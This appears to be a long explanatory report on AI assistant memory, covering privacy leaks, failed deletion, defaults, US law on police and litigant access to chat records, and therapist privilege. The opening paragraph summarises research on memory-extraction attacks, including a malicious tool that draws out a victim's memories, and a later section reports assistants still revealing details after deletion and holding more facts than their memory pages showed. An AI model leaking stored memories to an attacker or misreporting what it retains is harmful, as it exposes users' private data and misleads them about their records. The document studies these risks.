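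An attacker may not need a user's password to get at an assistant's memories. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) showed that carefully worded prompts could make agents reveal private records of past interactions. Developers commonly respond by keeping each user's memory separate. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes a way around this. The victim's own agent calls a malicious tool, which draws out the victim's memories over the rest of the session. Deleting memories after a set time wouldn't stop either attack, but it would limit how much the attacker could collect.

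People at home may also learn private information from an assistant's memory. Zaman and Hoque list shared family devices among the risks of stored health data. If a user's brother borrows the account to ask about sleep, the answer might mention the user's panic attacks. He would learn about them without opening the chat history or meaning to pry.

### Whether assistants forget on request

These benefits depend on whether forgetting works. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues gave five assistants details about invented people, deleted all the memories and chats, and then asked about those details. The details were unusual, so an assistant was unlikely to guess them. On average, ChatGPT still revealed the detail in 18% of its answers, Replika in 15%, Copilot in 10%, Gemini in 4% and Claude in 2%. Some deletions may not yet have taken effect, since OpenAI warns that they can take time.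 The study used only two invented people, so small differences between the assistants may not mean much.

Users also can't delete stored facts they can't see. With chat history switched off, direct questions recovered more facts than the memory pages showed, with an average gap of 21 percentage points.

Asking an assistant in conversation to forget something is even less reliable. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 135 such requests to six memory systems built for agents. A system passed if it had stored the information, removed it so thoroughly that trick questions could not recover it, kept unrelated memories, and could still learn similar facts later. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests. They either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user had asked.

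*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced an older benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, which includes a test called selective forgetting. As Xie and colleagues point out, the test checks only whether an agent answers with the latest version of a fact, and an agent can do that while keeping the old version. A stronger model doesn't necessarily do better on this test. In *CMI-Mem* (2026), the small Qwen3-4B and the much more capable Qwen3.7-Max both scored 44.2 when managing the same memory system, though the same model wrote the final answers in both cases, which may have hidden some of the difference.

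### What users lose

The most obvious loss when an assistant forgets is that its answers become less helpful. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks which equipment to buy. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it recommends a particular flash trigger for the user's camera. OpenAI chose the example to promote its product, but independent tests also show that memory helps. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the model's answers scored 0.94 out of 3 for helpfulness without history and between 1.68 and 1.82 with the six memory systems.

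Pulipaka and colleagues tested the effect of withholding memories by showing a model only those whose meaning was close enough to the question. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0 to 60%, the rate of unrelated facts fell from 50% to zero, and deference to stored beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, which made the memory almost useless. When a second model chose the relevant memories instead, unrelated facts fell from 50% to 31% and missed memories rose only from 19% to 27%, but deference barely fell.

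Some users need memory more than others. Someone whose own memory is failing may not be able to repeat information to an assistant at all. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans who use AI assistants or had cut back on them. Without memory, a blind user who needs suitable image descriptions every day, or a wheelchair user who needs step-free restaurants, has to disclose a disability again with each request. Memory spared the participants this repetition, but it also caused facts about their disabilities to appear where they didn't belong. One of the researchers, who is disabled herself, found that an assistant was putting her typing speed into unrelated emails.

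Disabled users also have reasons to want an assistant to forget. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents said they would prefer the AI if the images went to a technology company.

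People who use chatbots for emotional support face a similar conflict. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), one participant said a chatbot with access to their backstory made them feel heard, and another was glad not to "start from scratch each time". But about a third of participants said privacy controls, especially deletion, let them be more honest.

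Forgetting can also destroy a record that the user needs. If the driver's lawyers claim that the panic attacks began before the accident, a dated chat from the week after it might help the user answer them. If an agent books the wrong clinic and the clinic charges a cancellation fee, the action log may be the only evidence of what the user asked for. Users could export their records before they expire, but only if they expected a dispute. Automatic deletion can catch them unprepared. *Adverse Update*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes ChatGPT overwriting saved details without warning, including details the user had relied on for long creative projects.

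### How many people turn memory off

Good figures are hard to find, and the available ones are indirect. In Zaman and Hoque's study, 766 of 1,057 people (72%) had at least one saved memory, as did 65 of 80 (81%) in the study by Dash and colleagues. The rest may have turned memory off, or ChatGPT may have saved nothing about them.

Few people seem to remove things when given the chance. Jain and colleagues let the 38 students in their study withdraw any query from it. Six students withdrew a total of 14 queries, out of more than 3,000. The students knew that researchers were collecting their chats, so they may have kept sensitive questions out of them. Companies also give users reasons to leave memory on. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the annual review of a user's chats is available only to users with both memory settings on.

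### The dispute over defaults

If few people change their settings, the default determines whether assistants remember most users. Jarin and colleagues report that memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Replika. Among the assistants they surveyed, only Mistral's has it off by default.

People who want assistants to forget unless told to keep argue that users who say nothing about storage haven't agreed to it. Users mention a symptom to get an answer, and few expect it to become part of a profile. They also can't judge the risk at the time, because a booking code that seems harmless may become revealing only when the assistant learns what it means. Wrongly forgetting a fact is also easier to fix than wrongly keeping it, because a user can repeat a forgotten fact but can't take back one that the assistant has already emailed to someone.

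People who want assistants to keep information unless told to forget it reply that users can't predict what they will need either. Frazier and Joseph describe someone who tells an agent to forget their peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and months later asks the agent to order lunch, which could put them in hospital. Frazier and Joseph also doubt that constant requests for permission would protect anyone, since tired users might accept everything, as many do with website cookies. When Taheri and colleagues discussed a keep-or-forget choice for each message with eight people, four rejected it. OpenAI says that much of the useful context comes up naturally in conversation and that users would never think to save it.

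It might help if the assistant asked before using a memory, as one participant wanted in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions. Asking first would prevent an awkward reminder, but the provider would still hold the information. Another participant cared more about being able to mark memories as wrong or out of date.

A default can also depend on the subject. Claude's opt-in rule for health topics suits someone who mentions panic attacks once and doesn't want them remembered. It poorly suits a disabled user who never wants to explain their condition again, because they first have to discover that the setting exists. Many participants in Taheri and colleagues' study wanted to control where a fact applies and how long it is kept. A user with that control could have the assistant consider their wheelchair in every restaurant search but leave it out of every job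 application.

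## Who can compel a provider to hand over an assistant's records?

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment and the Stored Communications Act largely determine who can get an assistant's records from its provider. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which usually means that police need a warrant. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute from 1986, limits what some technology companies may disclose and to whom. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private litigants, so if the user with panic attacks sues the driver, only the Act and the ordinary rules of evidence and discovery can keep the driver's lawyers from getting the chats from the provider.

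For police, the central issue is whether getting a customer's records from a company counts as a search. For decades it usually didn't, because under the third-party doctrine a person has no Fourth Amendment privacy interest in information they voluntarily give to someone else.

### How the doctrine grew and shrank

The modern definition of a search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning in illegal bets. Without a warrant, they attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded his side of the calls. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth, because the Fourth Amendment protects people and not just places, and someone who shuts the door of a phone booth can expect not to be overheard. In a separate opinion, Justice John Marshall Harlan supplied the test that courts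 still use, under which the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that the person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court applied this test to records held by a company. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had given the information to the banks voluntarily, their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he had taken the risk that they would pass it on to the government.

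*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the rule to information that only a machine had handled. After a robbery in Baltimore, the victim began to receive calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police suspected Michael Smith and, without a warrant, had the phone company record the numbers dialled from his home, which included the victim's. The Court held that this was not a search, because Smith had voluntarily conveyed the numbers to the phone company. It made no difference that the company used automatic equipment instead of a human operator. But the device recorded only the numbers, not what anyone said.

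The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) points out that these two decisions, read broadly, would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, refused to read them that way for email. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in their content. Warshak's provider only carried messages between him and other people, as a post office does, whereas Miller's bank was the intended recipient of his information and used it in its own business.

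The Supreme Court first limited the doctrine for digital records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. One phone company produced 127 days of records, with an average of 101 locations a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining the records was a search. They revealed far more about Carpenter's life than a list of dialled numbers, and they let police retrace his past movements. He also hadn't shared them in any ordinary sense, because people can hardly avoid carrying phones and phones create these records automatically.

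The Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. It held only that obtaining seven days of records is a search. It used that figure because police had ordered seven days of records from a second company, although people often cite the 127 days. The Court did not decide whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

### *Chatrie* and the two hours

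The Court considered shorter periods in *Chatrie*, which it decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026. Police had obtained two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements from Google's Location History. Six justices held that this was a search, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them.

The government argued that two hours of location data reveals little. Kagan replied that one trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer, and that police with access to a complete database can pick exactly the hours they want. The recordings in *Katz* had lasted only 18 minutes. The government conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but argued that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan answered that whether the police have conducted a search can't depend on what they find.

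The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, since Location History was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly prompted people to switch it on and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't work correctly without it. Google didn't tell users in the prompt how often it would record their location or that the government might obtain the records.

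More importantly for other technologies, she refused to decide Fourth Amendment protection feature by feature. Sending an email, uploading a photo and adding a calendar entry are optional too, and people carry smartphones to do such things. In her view, they don't give up their privacy by doing them.

Kagan also compared Location History, which users consult and can edit, to a personal journal. The Supreme Court held that in this respect it resembles emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers.

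Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He would instead ask whether the government searched a person's "papers" or "effects", the words of the Fourth Amendment. Google's terms called the location data the user's information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it. In Gorsuch's view, these rights made the data Chatrie's property, even though Google held it and could use it too.

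Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought Google was in the same position as Miller's bank, because Google used location data to sell advertising and told users that it might share the data with police. He warned that the majority's reasoning had no clear limit and asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of this part of his dissent. In a short opinion of her own, she accepted *Carpenter* but concluded that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

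Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas also objected to deciding the case at all, partly because the ruling was unlikely to help Chatrie. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, which must consider whether police had probable cause at each of the three steps and whether the warrant described each step precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found at least the second and third steps unlawful, because officers could choose for themselves which phones to investigate further. They had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

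### Chats, memories and inferences

*Chatrie* concerned location data, so it doesn't settle whether police need a warrant for conversations with an assistant. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, by the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), argues that police do need one. They read *Warshak* as protecting the content of what someone writes, and *Chatrie* as defeating the argument that users give up that protection by handing the text to a company.

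Chats are at least as revealing as location records. Two hours of location data might show that a user visited a therapist, while their chats could show that they have panic attacks, when the attacks began and what they fear will happen next. Users can also reread and delete their chats, much as Chatrie could review and edit his location records.

The main difficulty in applying *Warshak* to chats is that it protected messages passing through a provider on their way to someone else. An AI company's own model reads the prompt and writes the reply, and if the user's settings allow it, the company trains future models on both. In that respect, the company resembles Miller's bank more than a post office. But Google also received Chatrie's location data and used it in its own business, and the Court still protected the data. After *Chatrie*, it is hard to argue that a chat loses protection merely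 because the provider receives and uses it. A court could still limit the decision to location data. Alito wrote that search histories remain within the third-party doctrine, and the majority did not say otherwise.

WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in *Chatrie* supporting neither side, predicts in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* that courts will be more likely to protect material the more users treat it as their own, or the more it reveals about their personal activities. By that standard, the memories an assistant shows its user have a good claim to protection. Someone who can read, correct and delete "has had panic attacks since the accident" on a settings page has much the same control over that memory as Chatrie had over the record of his travels.

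Inferences are a harder case. Suppose that after several chats about taking the bus, the assistant notes that the user may be afraid to drive. The user never wrote this and may never see it. Under Gorsuch's approach, the note might not count as the user's property, because the user can't review, export or delete it. *Carpenter* is more helpful to the user, since it protected records that phone companies had created for their own purposes and that few customers knew about. The Court considered how much the records revealed and how little choice people had in creating them. A provider's internal safety score is probably closer to a bank's business record, though a score for suicide risk could be very revealing.

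It would also make little sense to protect the chats but not a summary of them. The majority held that there had been a search in Chatrie's case, although Alito argued that police had obtained only a spreadsheet of facts that Google had compiled from his Location History files, not the files themselves.

Courts had given little guidance on this by the summer of 2026. In May, the Congressional Research Service reported that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. In mid-July, after *Chatrie*, Suarez and Mieczkowski wrote that the law was still unsettled and that the Supreme Court had not answered the question. The question doesn't arise if police get a warrant, as they did in the best-known cases. According to the National Law Review, a judge in The New York Times' civil copyright case against OpenAI reasoned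 in January that ChatGPT users gave the company their data voluntarily, but that was before *Chatrie*.

### What the Stored Communications Act requires

Congress passed the Act partly because it doubted that the Constitution protected data held by outside computer operators. The Act gives that data some protection whatever the courts decide about the Fourth Amendment. The legal process police need to get the data depends on what kind of data it is. The table applies the Act's categories to an assistant's records, assuming that the Act covers the provider.

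| Data held by the provider | Examples | What police need | Can a private litigant subpoena it from the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic account information | Name, payment method, session times, IP addresses | A subpoena | Yes |
| Other records that don't reveal content | Which features the user opened, how many messages they sent | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation | Yes |
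| Content | Prompts, answers, uploaded files and probably memories | In practice, a warrant | Generally not |

The court order in the second row requires less evidence than a warrant. Police used such orders to get Carpenter's location records, but they would now need a warrant for them.

The last row includes "in practice" because the text of the Act still lets police obtain some content, including emails more than 180 days old, with a subpoena or a court order if they notify the user. *Warshak* held this part of the Act unconstitutional. The decision binds only courts in the Sixth Circuit, but large providers elsewhere generally insist on a warrant for content.

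The Act defines content as any information about the substance, purport or meaning of a communication. This definition may protect memories and inferences more clearly than the Fourth Amendment does. A note that the user has panic attacks is information about the substance of a chat, even if the assistant wrote it. An agent's action log would probably have to be divided, because the symptoms the agent typed into a clinic's booking form look like content, while the time it opened the form looks like an ordinary record.

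The Act's coverage of AI providers is less certain than the table suggests. The Act applies to services that let people send or receive electronic communications, and to services that offer the public computer storage or processing. Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre, argues that AI companies fall into at least one of these categories and that both prompts and answers are content. It notes that courts have treated information typed into website forms as content, and it takes a federal warrant to OpenAI as a sign that the government agrees.

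Two passages in the Act could be read as leaving some chats unprotected. For storage and processing services, the Act protects content only if the provider holds it solely to provide those services and isn't authorised to access it for other purposes. A company that trains its models on users' chats arguably has that authorisation, so a user's training setting could affect whether the Act protects their chats. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. If the AI company is the intended recipient of a prompt, it might be free to hand the prompt over.

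If courts accepted either argument, police could subpoena any chat that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect. Private litigants could also demand chats from the provider.

### Private lawsuits

The Act forbids the providers it covers from disclosing content unless an exception applies. The exceptions include user consent and warrants, but not subpoenas from private litigants. Courts have therefore generally refused to enforce such subpoenas for the content of emails and private messages. The driver's lawyers could probably learn from OpenAI when the user had been chatting, but not what the user wrote.

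The lawyers can still demand the conversations from the user in discovery. The Act therefore mainly protects the user against lawyers who try to get the conversations from the provider without the user's knowledge, or to recover a chat that the user no longer has. On a work account, the employer may be able to consent to disclosure instead of the user, because the Act accepts the subscriber's consent for storage and processing services.

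A subpoena to the provider can also fail because the records are protected legal research and work product. A New York state judge blocked one for a user's ChatGPT records on those grounds in 2026, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

### Finding a user by their prompts

Police usually ask a provider for the records of someone they have already identified, but in 2025 they used ChatGPT prompts to look for an unidentified suspect. An undercover federal agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with a person who ran dark-web sites for child sexual abuse material. Investigators knew only the person's username, but the suspect talked about using ChatGPT and shared some harmless exchanges, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

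In September 2025, prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account that had sent a particular prompt on about 18 April and received certain answers. They also demanded the user's name, login details, session history and IP addresses for that month. Pfefferkorn recounts in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and that the government had since arrested a suspect. Forbes called the warrant the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data.

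Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. The combination of an unusual prompt and long, specific answers was very unlikely to match more than one account, and investigators had ample evidence against that account's user. She is more worried about what she calls reverse prompt warrants, which would demand the identity of everyone who asked an assistant about some subject. Police already make similar demands of search engines. She points out that a demand for everyone who searched for the address of a burned building might identify the arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

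Police looking for a driver who fled a crash might similarly ask a provider to identify everyone nearby who told an assistant about an accident that week. The user with panic attacks would be on that list despite being the victim. Persistent memory could make such searches easier, because it turns long conversations into short statements that a provider could search across many accounts.

Courts disagree about whether searches of this kind are lawful. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. *Chatrie* left the issue open. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court found that the state constitution protects search histories and said that judges must examine warrants for them with special care, because searching for information is part of free expression. But it allowed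 prosecutors to use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Suarez and Mieczkowski suggest that this free-speech argument may be stronger for chats than for searches, because people explain themselves more fully to an assistant.

A provider can also resist. OpenAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn quotes it, requires police to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". She asks how OpenAI would apply this rule to a warrant that matches many users, and whether it could change its systems so that it couldn't search for a prompt, as Google did with location data. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half.

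### *United States v. Kim*

Richard Kim, the former chief executive of the startup Zero Edge, is a more typical target because prosecutors already knew who he was. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with securities and wire fraud, alleging that he had taken about $4 million from the company to trade cryptocurrency and gamble in an online casino (*Tech Company CEO Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). Prosecutors later obtained a warrant for his ChatGPT records.

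On 15 June 2026, Kim's lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to quash the warrant. They argued that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose Kim's privileged discussions with them (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). Kim said he had used AI tools for research on his case. The judge told OpenAI to wait while she considered the motion.

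Prosecutors replied that a chatbot is not a lawyer and that its users can't reasonably expect confidentiality. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) had already accepted similar arguments about Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Later in June, Schofield declined to quash the warrant. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that she did not decide whether any of the records were privileged, but left Kim free to claim privilege for specific items later. The possibility that some records were privileged was therefore not enough to stop OpenAI from handing them over.

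Kim at least had a chance to object first. Under the Act, police with a warrant don't have to notify the user, and a court can order the provider to keep the demand secret. Many users would learn of the search only after the police had their chats, if at all.

### What a warrant does and doesn't prevent

Even if courts extend *Chatrie* to everything an assistant stores, police can still get the records with a warrant. The probable cause requirement protects users from police who are merely curious, but it offers much less protection to someone whose chats contain evidence, such as the Florida defendant who allegedly asked ChatGPT about leaving a person in a dumpster.

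A short retention period may not help once an investigation has begun. The Act requires a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days if police ask, and for another 90 if they renew the request. Police can make these requests without a judge's approval and apply for a warrant later. If a provider erases deleted chats after 30 days and police ask on day 29, a chat that would have been erased the next day can remain available for months.

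In an emergency, police may not need a warrant. The Act lets a provider voluntarily give content to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Courts also allow searches without a warrant when the need is urgent enough, and Chatrie left that exception in place.

A court may admit evidence even if the search was unlawful. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the geofence warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the location data because the officers had reasonably relied on a warrant that a magistrate had approved. Warshak won his argument about email, but prosecutors could still use his messages because investigators had relied in good faith on the Act. Chatrie could lose for the same reason when the Fourth Circuit reconsiders his case.

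Police can also get a warrant to search the property of someone they don't suspect, if they have good reason to believe the evidence is there. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that police could search a student newspaper's office for photographs of a violent protest, although they didn't suspect the newspaper of any crime. If prosecutors charged the driver over the accident, police could seek a warrant for the injured user's chats, including the one about panic attacks, to find out what the user had said about the crash.

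## What does therapist privilege cover, and would it cover an assistant?

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court established a privilege in federal courts for conversations with a psychotherapist. The case involved a police officer who went to counselling after she killed a man.

### *Jaffee v. Redmond*

On 27 June 1991, Mary Lu Redmond answered a call about a fight at an apartment complex in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, and shot and killed Ricky Allen. Redmond said Allen was chasing another man with a butcher's knife and was about to stab him. Allen's relatives testified that he was unarmed. His estate sued her for excessive force and wrongful death.

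After the shooting, Redmond had about 50 sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. The estate's lawyers wanted Beyer's notes to use in cross-examining Redmond. The trial judge ordered the two women to disclose the notes, and they refused. He then told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond, and the jury awarded the estate $545,000. An appeals court ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court agreed, by seven votes to two, that the sessions were privileged.

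Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets federal judges develop privileges "in the light of reason and experience". Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a doctor can often treat a physical illness by examining the patient and running tests, but a therapist needs the patient to talk frankly about memories and fears, which the mere possibility of disclosure could prevent. He argued that the public would suffer too, because a traumatised officer who can't get confidential help might quit, or stay on patrol untreated. Courts would lose little evidence, he reasoned, because without a privilege many patients would never make the admissions their opponents want to use. He also noted that all 50 states already had some form of the privilege, and that a state's promise of secrecy would mean little if federal courts ignored it.

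The Court extended the privilege to social workers because they provided much of the country's mental health treatment, often to people who couldn't afford a psychiatrist. An advisory committee had left them out of a draft rule in 1972, when only 12 states regulated social workers, but all 50 did by 1996.

The appeals court would have let judges override the privilege when the need for evidence outweighed the patient's privacy. Stevens rejected this approach. He called an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all", because patients have to know when they speak whether a court will protect what they say.

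Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, said the majority had ignored the "occasional injustice" the privilege would cause to people who could no longer prove a valid claim or defence. He pointed out that people had always confided in parents, friends and bartenders, and that no privilege covers a talk with one's mother. He asked how psychotherapy had thrived before the privilege existed if patients wouldn't speak freely without it. He also doubted that social workers had enough training in therapy to justify extending the privilege to them, and thought the decision belonged to Congress.

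### What the patient has to show

Under the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Ghane* (2012), therapist privilege requires a confidential communication with a licensed psychotherapist in the course of diagnosis or treatment. A federal trial court held in *Speaker ex rel. Speaker v. County, San Bernardino* that the person who claims the privilege has to prove that it applies.

Hessam Ghane, a chemist with a history of mental illness, went to an emergency room in 2003 because he felt suicidal. As part of the standard admission routine, a physician's assistant asked how he would kill himself. Ghane said he had cyanide in his apartment. Police found about 177 grams of it, and prosecutors charged him with possessing a chemical weapon. The next day, Ghane told his psychiatrist that he had thoughts of harming people connected with the Corps of Engineers.

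The Eighth Circuit held that the privilege covered what Ghane told the psychiatrist but not what he told the physician's assistant, who assessed new patients and provided no mental health treatment. It made no difference that the assistant's notes went into the chart that accompanied Ghane to the psychiatric ward.

The privilege also requires that the conversation be part of therapy, even when the counsellor is licensed. In *United States v. Romo* (Ninth Circuit, 2005), a prisoner told a licensed counsellor that he had written a threatening letter to the president. The counsellor had treated him before, but this meeting wasn't therapy, so the counsellor could testify.

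The privilege belongs to the patient, who can waive it. Ghane had signed a form that let the hospital release information to "anyone". The court held that he hadn't waived the privilege, because the psychiatrist never explained that prosecutors might use his words against him. But it considered the error harmless and upheld his conviction.

By that standard, clicking "accept" on an assistant's terms of service would be a poor waiver. But the same terms could show that the chat was never confidential, and the user would have to prove that it was.

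Even a successful privilege claim protects only the conversation. The driver's lawyers could still ask the user's friends about the panic attacks, and the friends would have to answer.

### When patients put their mental state at issue

Privilege may not protect users who sue over their own mental condition, whether they confided in a therapist or an assistant. The 1972 draft rule made an exception for cases in which patients rely on their mental condition as part of a claim or defence. Congress never enacted the draft, but courts still consult it. Many would find it unfair for someone to demand money for psychological harm while hiding the best evidence about its cause.

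Federal courts disagree about what a plaintiff has to claim before losing the privilege. Some say any serious claim for emotional distress is enough, while others say the plaintiff must rely on the therapy sessions themselves. In *Koch v. Cox* (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the privilege for an employee who had acknowledged his depression but no longer sought compensation for emotional distress.

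Opponents may ask for psychiatric records even when a plaintiff claims only physical harm. In *Osborne v. JMR Transportation, Inc*, a judge ordered Roger Osborne to produce psychiatric records, although he argued that his claim involved no psychiatric injury. The California Workers' Compensation Appeals Board granted his petition to review the order.

So even if a court treated an assistant exactly like a therapist, the driver's lawyers might well get the chat about panic attacks. The user might be able to keep it private by dropping the claim for psychological harm, but would then give up compensation for that harm.

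### Danger to others

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. That may mean warning the victim or calling the police. Most states now allow or require therapists to break confidentiality in such cases.

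But a therapist who warns the target of a patient's threat doesn't necessarily have to testify against the patient later. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Chase* (2003) distinguishes confidentiality, which stops a psychiatrist from telling other people what a patient said, from privilege, which keeps her from testifying about it. Among the western states in that circuit, only California lets a therapist testify about such threats in state court.

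In a footnote to *Jaffee*, the Court said the privilege must sometimes give way, for example if only the therapist's disclosure can avert serious harm. Federal appeals courts disagree about how the footnote applies at a criminal trial.

In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Glass* (1998), a psychiatric patient told his doctor that he wanted to shoot Bill and Hillary Clinton. The doctor released him several days later, and the Secret Service learned of the threat only after the patient left his father's home. The court would allow the doctor's testimony only if the threat was serious and disclosure was the only way to prevent harm. It sent the case back because nobody had established either point.

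In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), the Sixth Circuit rejected any exception to the privilege for dangerous patients. The defendant was a postal worker who had made threats against his supervisor during therapy. The Ninth and Eighth Circuits later agreed. The courts reasoned that a warning protects someone now, while testimony months later mostly proves a past act, and that patients would stop talking if their therapist might help to convict them. In the Ninth Circuit case, *United States v. Chase*, the jury acquitted Chase of the threats he made to his psychiatrist but convicted him over one he made to a clinic's telephone operator, which was not privileged.

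In *United States v. Auster* (2008), the Fifth Circuit used different reasoning. John Auster, a retired police officer, told his therapist that he would take violent revenge if a company cut his benefits. He knew from experience that his therapists passed such threats on. The court held that he therefore couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, and that without confidentiality there was no privilege. It didn't decide whether there is a separate exception for dangerous patients.

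*Auster* is the worst of these decisions for chatbot users. Providers disclose that they may review chats, and they sometimes report dangerous users to the police. A user who knows this and types a threat is in much the same position as Auster. The Ninth Circuit would answer that someone who expects a warning to a victim doesn't necessarily expect testimony in court.

### Examinations, unlicensed counsellors and ordinary doctors

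When a judge orders a psychiatric examination, the psychiatrist reports to the court and isn't treating anyone. The 1972 draft therefore excluded these examinations from the privilege, though the Constitution may still limit how prosecutors use them. In *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), a psychiatrist who had examined a murder defendant to assess his fitness for trial later testified that he would remain dangerous, and the defendant was sentenced to death. The Supreme Court held that using the testimony violated his rights, because nobody had warned him that he could stay silent and that prosecutors might use his answers.

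The best precedent for extending the privilege beyond licensed therapists is the Ninth Circuit's *Oleszko v. State Compensation Insurance Fund* (2001). Oksana Oleszko sued her employer for discrimination and wanted to know what other employees had told the company's counselling service. None of the counsellors was a licensed psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker, but the court protected the conversations. The counsellors had relevant training, their job was to draw out painful personal information, and they referred people to licensed therapists and helped those who couldn't otherwise afford treatment. The service kept its files in a locked cabinet and shredded them after five years, so employees had both legal privilege and scheduled deletion.

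The Ninth Circuit contrasted these counsellors with volunteers who answered the phone at an Alcoholics Anonymous office. Another court had refused to protect calls to those volunteers, because they had no training in counselling and didn't present themselves as counsellors.

Federal courts don't recognise a general privilege for conversations with a doctor. Someone who asks an assistant about a rash or a blood test therefore couldn't claim privilege in a federal prosecution, even if the assistant were a doctor.

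### Different rules in different states

In federal court, Rule 501 applies state privilege law, rather than the federal privilege, to civil claims that rest on state law. A claim over a car accident normally rests on state law, so the driver's lawyers would have to look up the privilege statute of a particular state.

These statutes differ greatly. Scalia's 1996 dissent lists exceptions to the social-worker privilege. Illinois excluded information about homicide, Texas excluded criminal prosecutions altogether, and Delaware excluded anything about a "harmful act". Some legislatures had also protected occupations unrelated to health, such as private detectives in Michigan, who had a privilege for what clients told them.

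### Three products

The table applies the federal requirements to three ways in which the user might write about the panic attacks.

| | General assistant used for comfort | Wellness app | Tool used under a licensed clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a licensed therapist? | No | Not unless one supervises the service | Yes, the clinician |
| Is the exchange confidential? | Doubtful, since the provider may review or disclose it | Depends on who can read and use the data | Probably, if the vendor handles data only for the clinician |
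| Is it for diagnosis or treatment? | Hard to show, since people use the assistant for everything | Arguable, unless the app disclaims treatment | Yes, if the clinician makes it part of treatment |
| Would a court protect it? | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Quite possibly |

A user of a general assistant could make the same argument the Court made about social workers, since an assistant is also cheap and available to people who can't afford a therapist. Robbins argues in *Against an AI Privilege* that the law protects relationships, not functions. A calculator can do some of an accountant's work, but nobody proposes a privilege for calculators. The company that runs an assistant can also rewrite its terms of service, whereas a therapist who betrays a patient can lose their licence.

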